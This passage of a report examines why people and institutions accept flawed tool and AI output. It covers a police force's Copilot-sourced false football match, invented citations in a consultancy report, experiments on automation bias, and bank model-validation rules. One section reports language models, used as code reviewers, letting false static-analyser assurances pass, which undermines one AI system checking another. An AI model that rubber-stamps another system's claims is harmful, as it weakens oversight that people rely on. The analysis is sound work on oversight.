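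The match then went from Copilot's answer into an eight- or nine-page document, and from there to the advisory group. The officer who used Copilot and whoever compiled the document could both have looked up the fixture. Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara, who commanded the operation, could have asked for the source of each incident, as could members of the group. Each of them probably assumed the intelligence had already been checked, since officers and their partners normally treat a formal assessment that way, but this is an inference from the result.

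### Three explanations to Parliament

The force had reason to investigate the error well before January. On 24 November the policing minister, Jones (2025), wrote to Guildford about press coverage of the force's intelligence. The Jewish Chronicle reported that when Guildford appeared before the committee, he conceded that the West Ham claim was "completely wrong" and said he had been told that it came from "social media scraping". He added that the claim was one element in the document and that the force stood by its "key tenets".

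He later gave MPs a second explanation, that the mistake came from "one individual doing one Google search", and denied that the force used AI. In his January letter he withdrew this too and offered a "profound apology". He wrote that he and O'Hara had believed the Google search explanation until the previous Friday, and that he had never intended to mislead the committee. Steerpike, the Spectator's political columnist, quotes both the claim and the retraction.

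Guildford may well have been sincere. A chief constable depends on what his staff tell him, and an officer might honestly describe a question to Copilot as a search. But the explanation had already changed once, so Guildford had reason to ask the officer exactly what he or she had done. Instead he passed on the new explanation without verifying it, as his force had done with the original claim.

O'Hara had also suggested to MPs that members of Birmingham's Jewish community supported the ban. Guildford corrected this in a letter reported by Dolan (2025) on 30 December, admitting that there was "no documented feedback" showing such support. No AI tool is known to have played a part in this claim.

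### The inspectorate's view

In January the Chief Inspector of Constabulary, who inspects police forces in England and Wales, sent the Home Secretary his preliminary views. He found that confirmation bias had influenced the recommendation, according to Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek or accept evidence for what one already believes. He cautioned that his views might change as he gathered more information.

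If he is right, the false match was a favourable output, because it supported a ban that the force was already inclined to recommend. The force would probably have looked more closely at a search result showing that Maccabi's supporters had behaved well in London. The claim about Jewish support for the ban also favoured the force's position. But two errors are a small sample, and if each were equally likely to favour either side, both would favour the ban a quarter of the time.

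The force's confirmation bias also suggests that it might have made the same recommendation without Copilot. Guildford's defence of the key tenets resembles Deloitte's defence of its findings but is weaker. Other investigators broadly supported Deloitte's main conclusion, whereas the inspector criticised the reasoning behind the police recommendation, and removing the West Ham match would not fix that reasoning.

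By 23 February 2026 the Home Affairs Committee had published its own report on the ban, and West Midlands Police had an acting chief constable. The acting chief constable signed the force's reply, which is listed under the committee's name as *Letter from the Acting Chief Constable of West Midlands Police* (2026).

### Reviewers who rely on each other

Deloitte's false references included publishers, years and page ranges, which probably made them more convincing. Presentation probably mattered less for the false match in the police assessment. A plausible fixture between two real clubs was enough for the police, and there is little sign that the way it was presented persuaded anyone.

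A wish to believe the findings explains less in Deloitte's case. The report criticised the department that had paid for it, and the department had no obvious wish to believe it. Outside readers did welcome the conclusions. The Australian Council of Social Service, a long-standing critic of the system, used the "damning" report to demand an end to payment suspensions (ACOSS's *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*). But this came after publication, so it cannot explain how the errors got through in July.

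The best explanation is assumed checking, in which each reader relies on a check they assume someone else has made. Suppose three reviewers each independently catch a false reference 70% of the time. All three will miss it only about 3 times in 100 (0.3³). If each relaxes because of the other two and catches it just 20% of the time, all three will miss it about 51 times in 100 (0.8³). A single careful reviewer would do better than these three, missing it 30 times in 100.

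The reviewers may also all check the same thing. If they all check the format of a reference and none looks for the book, a third review will catch no more invented references than the first. Rating analysts made a similar mistake when they treated mortgage securities as separate risks.

Even people who know there are errors to find will miss some. When the department checked Deloitte's footnotes after the scandal broke, it noticed that three gave the wrong number for an Ombudsman's report, but it marked the same wrong number as accurate in two others.

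## Experiments on why people accept a tool's output

An inquiry can establish that someone accepted a wrong output, but seldom why. The person may have been saving time, found the output convincing, or had good grounds to expect it to be right. Experimenters can better distinguish these reasons because they decide when the tool will be wrong and can compare people who have it with people who don't. They have found that people often follow wrong advice, that trained and experienced people do it too, and that some people ignore tools that would have helped them.

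### Less work for the same answer

The obvious explanation is laziness, and the early experiments fit it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. As mentioned earlier, the students with the aid missed events it failed to flag. They also followed its wrong instructions even when their training and other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted it. They could have caught the mistake by looking at those instruments. But the students were novices with nothing at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a professional would do.

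In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), 181 recruiters assessed job applications with recommendations from AI tools of differing quality. Recruiters with the better tool spent less time on each application and were less accurate than recruiters with the worse one. In a hypothetical case, a tool is wrong 25% of the time and the recruiter catches half of its mistakes, so 12.5% of the decisions are wrong. If a better tool is wrong only 15% of the time but the recruiter pays less attention and catches one mistake in ten, 13.5% are wrong. A large enough improvement in the tool would outweigh the loss of attention.

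The most detailed recent evidence comes from three experiments on *cognitive surrender* in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). Shaw and Nave use the term for adopting an AI system's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over a narrow task, such as a sum, but keeps control of the reasoning.

Participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. A chatbot based on GPT-4o appeared beside each question, and participants could choose whether to use it. It had hidden instructions to give the right answer to about half the questions and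 the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with one answered 71.0% correctly when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. They consulted it on slightly more than half the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

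The last figure probably overstates surrender. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach on their own, and more than half the answers given without a chatbot were wrong. Someone who thought of 10 cents, asked the chatbot and got the same answer counts as having followed it. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups.

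In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each question. In the third, some earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they got when they consulted the chatbot, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but still followed more than half. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot show which of them helped. The feedback also let participants discover how unreliable the chatbot was.

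The average scores are less discouraging than the scores on questions the chatbot answered wrongly. The figures below come from Shaw and Nave, except for the first experiment's average with a chatbot, which assumes the chatbot was wrong exactly half the time.

| Condition | Correct without chatbot | Correct with chatbot available |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 51% |
| Second, no time limit | 47% | 52% |
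| Second, 30 seconds per question | 33% | 39% |
| Third, no money or feedback | 42% | 50% |
| Third, money and feedback | 64% | 63% |

A chatbot that was wrong half the time seems to have helped slightly in four of the five conditions. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because in the second and third experiments each person answered only one question without the chatbot. Still, participants who averaged 46% alone had no strong reason to prefer their own answers to those of a chatbot that was right 50% of the time. The chatbot stopped helping when money and feedback made people more accurate than it was.

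The participants' confidence is harder to justify. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised their confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, about twice as much as it raised their accuracy. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

### What a check is worth

Someone who accepts a tool's output without checking it may be making a reasonable choice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes research that treats reliance as a decision based on three estimates: how often the tool is right, how often the user would be right alone, and what is at stake. People also have limited time, and checking one answer leaves less of it for others.

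A simple rule covers the case where the choice is between accepting an output and checking it first. A check pays when

error rate × catch rate × loss > cost of the check

The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong, the catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the check exposes, and the loss is the harm done by an error that gets through. Suppose a check costs $30 of someone's time and catches 80% of errors, each of which would otherwise cost $2,000. If 10% of outputs are wrong, the check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × $2,000 = $160, so it is worth making. If 1% are wrong, it saves only $16, so it is sensible to skip it. The break-even error rate is just under 2%.

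But errors are seldom spread evenly. Suppose the tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong, and 6 of those 10 are among 20 hard cases. The error rate in the hard cases is 30%, and each check there prevents an average of $480 in errors. Checking nothing costs $20,000 in errors. Checking everything costs $34,000, of which $30,000 is staff time and $4,000 comes from two missed errors. Checking only the 20 hard cases costs $600 in staff time and leaves about five errors, for a total of about $11,000.

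That saving depends on recognising the hard cases. A user who checks 20 outputs at random will usually find nothing wrong, and the expected total cost is about $20,280, slightly more than with no checking. Advice to "check a sample" is therefore little help to someone who can't tell which outputs are risky, though a random sample may at least show how often the tool fails.

The rule also assumes that the person checking bears the whole loss. If he bears only 5% of it, or $100 per error, a $30 check saves him $24 on average, even when 30% of outputs are wrong. He will skip it, although it would save everyone combined $480. Traders who received bonuses years before any losses were in a similar position.

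The argument that people reasonably skip checks that cost more than they save is a weak defence for lawyers who cite nonexistent cases. Suppose looking up a case costs $10, catches 80% of false citations and avoids the $5,000 penalty in *Mata* when it catches one. Looking it up is then worth the money whenever more than one citation in 400 is false. The method matters, because asking the same chatbot whether the case is real catches almost no false citations.

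*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of generative AI in medical education, reports that users defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. Deferring is sensible if the tool is reliable, but dangerous if the outputs that are hard to verify are also the ones it most often gets wrong, which seems likely in many fields.

### Wrong advice to doctors

Doctors are trained to judge an AI system's advice and have a duty to do so. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

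Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the tool's suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell much less among very experienced radiologists, but it still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The radiologists had some excuse for trusting the system. If 30% of a tool's suggestions are wrong, as 12 of the last 40 were, it will get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Ten correct suggestions were therefore evidence of a better tool, though the researchers had arranged them to mislead. But the radiologists could also see the mammogram, and their task was to assess it. A good record is a reason to spend less time looking for errors, but it should have counted for less once the suggestion didn't match the image.

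*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, and all could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the recommendations were free of errors. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate mistakes into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

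Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those given flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the flawed advice did no harm on the three cases where it was correct, the loss on the other three averaged about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who read the bad advice was therefore probably larger than these figures.

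The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the first group rather than bad advice harming the second. It is also unclear whether the doctors given flawed advice would have done better alone. Because the trial included no untrained doctors, the course may have helped doctors resist flawed advice, but it clearly did not make them immune to it.

A second trial, reported in the 2026 preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to help doctors tell good recommendations from bad. It gave 72 doctors trained in AI recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher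 than the others, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9.

In terms of the checking rule, the traffic light marked the hard cases. Its rating was an average from three other language models, so it may work less well on a ward. Researchers had inserted the errors in this experiment, and other models may spot an inserted error more easily than one they are all prone to make. If all the models made the same mistake, the light would turn green for a wrong diagnosis, and doctors who had learned to look at the light might check even less.

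### Longer explanations and the feeling of understanding

People may also accept a tool's output because it is polished, apart from any effort it saves them. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's answers with explanations of different lengths and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. This is good evidence that length affects belief, but the study did not test whether people with their own knowledge and a decision to make would act on that belief.

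Explanations can also help people find mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases. One group worked without AI. The other three groups received GPT-4 output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

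The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 9.7 points more accurate than the group with the ranked list. The two formats were similar in length, averaging 189 and 209 words, so length alone cannot explain the difference. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists with the ranked list agreed with it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether its reasoning was sound, compared with 30% in the step-by-step group.

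A list of five diagnoses looks cautious and follows normal medical practice, so it may have seemed thorough enough to accept. A step-by-step argument gives a radiologist specific claims to check against the image. This would fit earlier research, summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), which found that explanations can make overreliance worse but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone.

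The comparison has two weaknesses. First, GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned in steps, getting 16 of 20 diagnoses right, than when it gave a list, where the first item was right in 13. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step explanations was no longer significant. Second, the figures for wrong advice rest on only four cases in one format and seven in the other, and these were not all the same cases.

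Fluent output can also make people overestimate how much they understand. Liu and Gao cite research on office work in which people who received fluent help from a language model felt they understood a lot but learned the least. A user who mistakes shallow understanding for deep understanding has no reason to ask for training or a second opinion.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found a related effect among students, who spent less time on maths problems after generative AI arrived and retained less of what they studied. The paper contrasts this with calculators and spreadsheets, which made narrow tasks much faster without a similar loss of knowledge, and suggests that those tools left students to do the reasoning. It infers this from how the effect varied with students' age and supervision, which is indirect evidence of how they were thinking.

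*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people given AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. The paper leaves three explanations open: people trust the AI, having an answer available makes committing to one seem less risky, or fluent text suppresses the doubt that would make them pause. Only the third explanation depends on how well the advice is written. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so the effect might be different, and much less harmful, with advice that is usually right.

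### Uneven ability

In 2023 researchers working with the Boston Consulting Group gave some of 758 consultants access to GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, such as proposing new products, consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results than those without it. On another task, which the researchers designed so the model would probably get it wrong, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged frontier", because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it.

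GPT-4 is long out of date, and its particular failures are no guide to newer systems, but the abilities of newer systems are also uneven. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. A user who has watched a tool solve a hard problem will naturally expect it to solve an easy one, as a person would. That expectation makes the risky cases in the checking rule hard to recognise.

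Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people react to an AI tool's errors on easy and hard tasks. Their 577 American participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five of them wrong. The errors were in the simplest diagrams for some participants and in the most complex for others.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under these rules, the best strategy is to bid exactly what you think the chance is worth. Someone who expects the tool to succeed 90% of the time should bid 45 cents, since bidding less risks missing a good price and bidding more risks overpaying.

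Participants bid 27 cents on average after seeing one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Average bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more, because such errors are more surprising.

The bids also suggest that people adjusted too little for the tool's errors. If the tool's success rate in the demonstration was a fair guide, the right bids were 45, 35 and 25 cents. Actual bids were too low in all three groups and fell by only 6 cents instead of 20, so participants underused the tool most when it was good and came close to the right level of use when it was poor. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool in the second part, and some may have doubted their skill or disliked gambling, which would explain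 low bids in general. Those reasons explain less well why seeing five times as many errors made so little difference.

### Refusing good advice

Other studies have found that people avoid tools that outperform them. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and to choose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, chose it less often than people who had not. This happened even when they had also seen the model outperform the human forecaster.

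People who abandon a model after seeing it err will make more mistakes if their own forecasts are worse. Someone who is wrong on 20 forecasts in 100 and abandons a model that is wrong on 12 will make 8 more mistakes per 100. False alarms cause the same disuse in hospitals, but here the tool was more accurate than the person, and a few visible errors were enough for people to abandon it.

In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The participants were making numerical estimates and forecasts, and algorithms are often better than people at these, so their preference was reasonable. In one of the experiments, experts gave less weight to the advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

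The two results are compatible because most of the people who preferred algorithms had not seen the algorithm fail, while those who avoided the model had. Together, the studies suggest that people start with a fairly high opinion of a calculation and lower it sharply after an error. By contrast, the participants in Anthis and colleagues' study lowered their bids only slightly, but they could not choose to draw the diagrams themselves for the same reward, so they were not comparing the tool with their own ability.

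Doctors can also get too little from a good tool. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 improved the diagnoses of doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well by itself, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes. Some doctors may have ignored correct suggestions and others may have asked poor questions, and warnings about overreliance would have done little to help either group.

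### When the user is a language model

Software increasingly reads a tool's output in place of a person, and language models, like people, can accept false information from a tool. Companies use these models to look for security flaws in computer code, often giving them notes from a *static analyser*, a program that examines code without running it. Liu and Gao tested what happens when those notes are false.

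The researchers took 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pairing a function that had a security flaw with its corrected version. A typical flaw might be copying data into memory without first checking that it fits. They asked 11 configurations of language models from four vendors whether the functions were safe, changing only the accompanying notes. Some notes were true, some gave false assurance by stating that a missing check was present, and others raised a false alarm by stating that a check was missing when it was there.

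True notes hardly changed accuracy. False assurances reduced one model's detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations, and reduced detection by 13 to 19 points for four of seven other models. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. The models' answers also disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances.

NASA's engineers and JPMorgan's staff likewise questioned alarming figures and let reassuring ones pass, and they had schedules, careers or bonuses to protect. A language model has no such incentives, so its lopsided results must have another cause. False alarms may be easier to refute. A reader can disprove "the check is missing" by finding the check, but disproving "the check is there" requires going through all the relevant code and concluding that nothing in it does the job. If the same is true of people, office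 workers may be lenient towards good news partly because it is hard to check. This is speculative, because similar mistakes in people and language models can have different causes.

Telling the models to be sceptical did not work reliably. The best such instruction raised accuracy by 18 points at first, then failed on new examples. Changing the procedure worked better. When a model first checked each note against the code in a separate step and then saw which notes had failed, its accuracy when given false assurances rose by 12 points. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been chance. Liu and Gao cite experimental evidence that people also overrely less if they have to decide before they see the AI's recommendation.

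The study covers isolated functions in two programming languages, and the false notes were invented for the experiment. It still gives reason for caution about having one AI system approve another's work. A second system that reads the first one's assurances may repeat them, in which case its approval provides almost no further evidence that the work is correct.

### Pay, hierarchy and deadlines

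None of these experiments reproduces the pressures in a bank or a government department. When researchers paid participants, they paid for accuracy, and nobody earned more by accepting a wrong output than by correcting it. A JPMorgan trader, by contrast, gained from a lower risk figure. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people overrely on tools even without such a motive, but they cannot show how much the motive increases overreliance. A researcher could test this by paying some participants for accuracy and others for each loan they approve, then giving both groups the same mistaken scores.

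Participants could also override the tool freely. A doctor in the Pakistani trial who disagreed with ChatGPT just wrote a different diagnosis. But a junior analyst who disagrees with an approved model may have to explain herself to a manager who wants the result, and if she is wrong, she will be blamed for departing from procedure. If she follows the model and is wrong, she shares the blame with others. Laws that require a person to review automated decisions depend on reviewers being free to disagree, and that freedom was mostly assumed in these experiments.

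Laboratory deadlines are also simple. A 30-second limit on a puzzle restricts how long someone can think about that puzzle, whereas an official with 40 files must decide which ones to spend her time on. An experiment that presents one task at a time cannot show whether people spend their limited checking time on the right cases. Under the checking rule, that choice can matter more than how much they check in total.

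Most of these experiments also used tools that made errors far more often than a tool an institution would keep using. Someone who gets feedback will probably notice within a few questions if a chatbot is wrong half the time. If it is wrong once in 100 answers, he will see an average of 99 correct ones before the first mistake, and will learn of that mistake only if somebody tells him. Participants may therefore have been more alert than office workers would be. But a volunteer who will never meet the patient or pay the debt has less reason to be careful than a professional, and may assume that a university would not supply a tool designed to mislead. Shaw and Nave tested each person in a single session, so they could not observe whether reliance changes over months of use.

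## Rules on model validation and human review

Bank supervisors have mainly tried to prevent misuse of decision tools through validation, in which specialists test a tool before and during its use. Lawmakers who regulate AI have put more weight on human review, in which a person looks at individual outputs and can reject them. American supervisors wrote detailed guidance on validation in 2011 and loosened it in April 2026. The European Union has made human review a legal requirement for many AI systems but has postponed the date it takes effect.

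### The guidance of 2011

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued their guidance, known to bankers as SR 11-7. The agencies attributed model risk mainly to errors in models and misuse of them. They noted that a bank can misuse a model unintentionally when its markets or customers change but the model does not. Rating analysts had misused a model this way when they kept a correlation of 0.3 for pools that had come to hold far more subprime debt.

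The agencies wanted validators to examine a model's design and data, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. They expected banks to review each model at least once a year. At the invented lender, someone examining the design would have asked whose repayment records the analysts had used. Monitoring would have shown that self-employed people had begun to apply, and comparing predictions with outcomes would have shown how often those applicants defaulted.

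Under the 2011 version of the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators should have no stake in whether a model passes, and banks could tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. Validators also need explicit authority to question developers, and a manager senior enough to get faults fixed.

The agencies did not expect users to do this job, because people are slower to question results that benefit them. They also warned that people may think a model is safe because its results look good for the bank. They suggested giving managers a range of estimates instead of a single figure, to avoid "spurious precision", and asked banks to define and measure any claim that a model errs on the safe side. NASA's engineers had made such a claim about the Crater model based on tests with small pieces of foam.

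To stop people ignoring a model's limits, the agencies wanted each bank to keep a central list of its models and any restrictions on their use, and to give risk staff the authority to enforce those restrictions. The restriction on page 14 of the lender's documentation would then have appeared on a list outside the sales department's control, and risk staff could have blocked the extension.

Banks that bought a model had to validate their own use of it. The vendor should supply test results and state where the product might fail, but the bank should also compare the model's predictions with its own outcomes. Many hospitals skipped that comparison when they adopted Epic's sepsis alert.

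JPMorgan approved its faulty value-at-risk model nine months after this guidance appeared. The guidance recommended, among other tests, running the old and new versions of a model side by side and comparing both with actual results. That would have been a good way to check whether the old model overstated the risk, but the bank's reviewers ran only a partial test of the new one. The guidance described much of what later went wrong but did not prevent it. It may still have prevented failures at other banks, which would be hard to see because there is no reason to hold an inquiry when a validator stops a bad model.

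### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, replaced the 21-page document with a 12-page one. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge and the main parts of validation. The agencies still expect banks to understand and monitor models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

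The biggest change is that the agencies now state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe or unsound practice. To criticize a bank for never validating an important model, an examiner therefore has to show that the omission led to such a breach or practice.

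The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with many complex models may need it too. The guidance also drops the annual review. The OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

Banks may now use a model before validation is complete if there is "an urgent business need", provided they pay more attention to its limitations, tell the people affected and consider extra controls. The 2011 guidance also allowed exceptions, but it gave a lack of data as the main example and suggested deadlines for finishing the work. In January 2012 an office at JPMorgan was over its risk limit, which staff could easily have described as an urgent business need.

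The agencies have dropped the warning about users who accept favourable results. They now say that managers may question a model "particularly when the outcomes are unexpected". That would not have helped at JPMorgan, where staff had predicted and wanted the fall in value at risk. The new text does mention conflicts of interest between the people who develop models and those who validate them.

### Which tools count as models

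In 2011 the agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn data into quantitative estimates. In 2026 they added the word "complex" and dropped "mathematical", "techniques" and "assumptions". They also excluded simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

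Footnote 3 of the new guidance excludes generative AI and *agentic AI*, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as making payments. Other kinds of AI remain covered. The agencies call the excluded systems "novel and rapidly evolving", but still expect banks to decide what controls are needed.

British supervisors chose a broader definition. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its model risk principles in May 2023 as SS1/23, and they took effect a year later. Under SS1/23, a model's output can be qualitative as well as numerical. Banks should also consider applying the principles to complex rule-based methods that materially affect their decisions, even if those methods are not models. *One inventory, one lifecycle*, a page by Moody's, which sells risk software, likewise describes SS1/23 as extending to wider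 decision-support tools and AI components. But the principles apply only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital, which leaves out many smaller banks.

The table applies the three definitions to tools from earlier sections. This is a thought experiment, because bank supervisors have no authority over hospitals, law firms or welfare departments.

| Tool | US, 2011 | US, 2026 | UK, SS1/23 |
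|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula | Model | Model | Model |
| JPMorgan's value-at-risk model | Model | Model | Model |
| Robodebt's income averaging | Arguably a model | Not a model | Arguably a model |
| Epic's sepsis score | Model | Model | Model |
| Chatbot drafting a legal brief | Not a model | Excluded | Probably a model |

The 2026 principles clearly apply to the copula and the sepsis score, since both use statistical theory to produce a number. They also apply to the second version of the sepsis score because it is built from decision trees, a form of AI that does not generate text.

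Value at risk is also a model under every definition, but the wrong divisor was an error in spreadsheet arithmetic. The agencies called spreadsheets "particularly prone to model risk" in 2011, but in 2026 they mentioned them only to exclude simple arithmetic. A careful validator would still check the divisor as part of a larger statistical model, but if a bank kept the same calculation in a separate file, its staff might argue that it didn't need validation.

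Income averaging shows the effect of the narrower definition most clearly. It estimates fortnightly income from an annual total by assuming that people earn the same amount every fortnight. It arguably met the 2011 definition of a model, but the 2026 definition excludes it as simple arithmetic. That exclusion is reasonable in general, because validating every sum a bank performs would be absurd. But a simple calculation can still rest on a false assumption, as Robodebt's did.

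The 2011 definition does not cover a chatbot that drafts a brief, because the output is text, although the agencies also wanted a rigorous control process for qualitative methods. The definition would probably cover the same chatbot if a loan officer asked it for a borrower's probability of default, because the answer would be a quantitative estimate. The 2026 guidance excludes the chatbot in both cases.

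### The case for flexibility and the fear of a gap

Supervisors and banks have a serious argument for lighter rules because validation delays useful models. Suppose a new fraud model would save a bank $40,000 a week and takes 12 weeks to validate, so waiting costs $480,000. If the model has a 10% chance of having a fault that would cost $2 million, and validation is certain to find it, waiting saves an average of only $200,000. Waiting is worthwhile only if that chance is above 24%. Requiring the same process for every model will therefore sometimes cost more than it saves.

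The OCC made a broader version of this argument in December 2025, when it warned that too little investment in new technology "may present material risks to long-term bank performance" (RegReport's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025)). American Banker's opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* describes SR 11-7 as a defence against bad models and credits its replacement with recognising the risk of not using models. It also suggests that the agencies left out generative AI because the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework. Even when American regulators only asked for information about machine learning some years earlier, dealers worried that the request would lead to rules that stifled innovation, according to *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*.

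The argument's weakness is that somebody has to estimate the 10%, and the people who know the model best often want it running. In January 2012, JPMorgan's traders would have estimated a very low chance of a serious fault. Flexibility works better when the person who decides how much validation a model needs does not gain from a quick approval.

Critics also fear that the least understood tools now have the least guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers must resolve many concerns about AI, especially AI agents, for themselves. The OCC has said banks may consider using generative and agentic AI more widely for "material financial decisions", although it listed validation and a lack of explainability among the difficulties (Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026)).

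When they published SR 26-2, the agencies promised to issue a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future", but by mid-November 2026 they did not appear to have done so. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a request the FDIC published on a different subject, its examinations of banks' computer systems.

Meanwhile, the three agencies were asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether people remain involved in key decisions and how a bank could shut an agent down, people familiar with the matter told Reuters in October (Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026)). Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the state regulators' umbrella group had published questions about AI for examiners to use.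 State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, including many far below the $30 billion mark.

On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence", the government's new term for AI. The OCC wrote the document with the help of AI and says a human reviewed, edited and approved it. Examiners may classify a system by the harm it could do and how much it does without human approval, regardless of its technical sophistication. The OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Robodebt would have ranked near the top for risk by that standard, because it raised debts by itself and many people had no practical way to dispute them.

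The framework is also stricter about limits than SR 26-2. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), examiners may treat an AI system acting outside its approved purpose as a failure of control even when the result looks reasonable. An institution that enforces a limit only after a bad result can go on breaking it for a long time, as NASA did while foam struck shuttles that landed safely.

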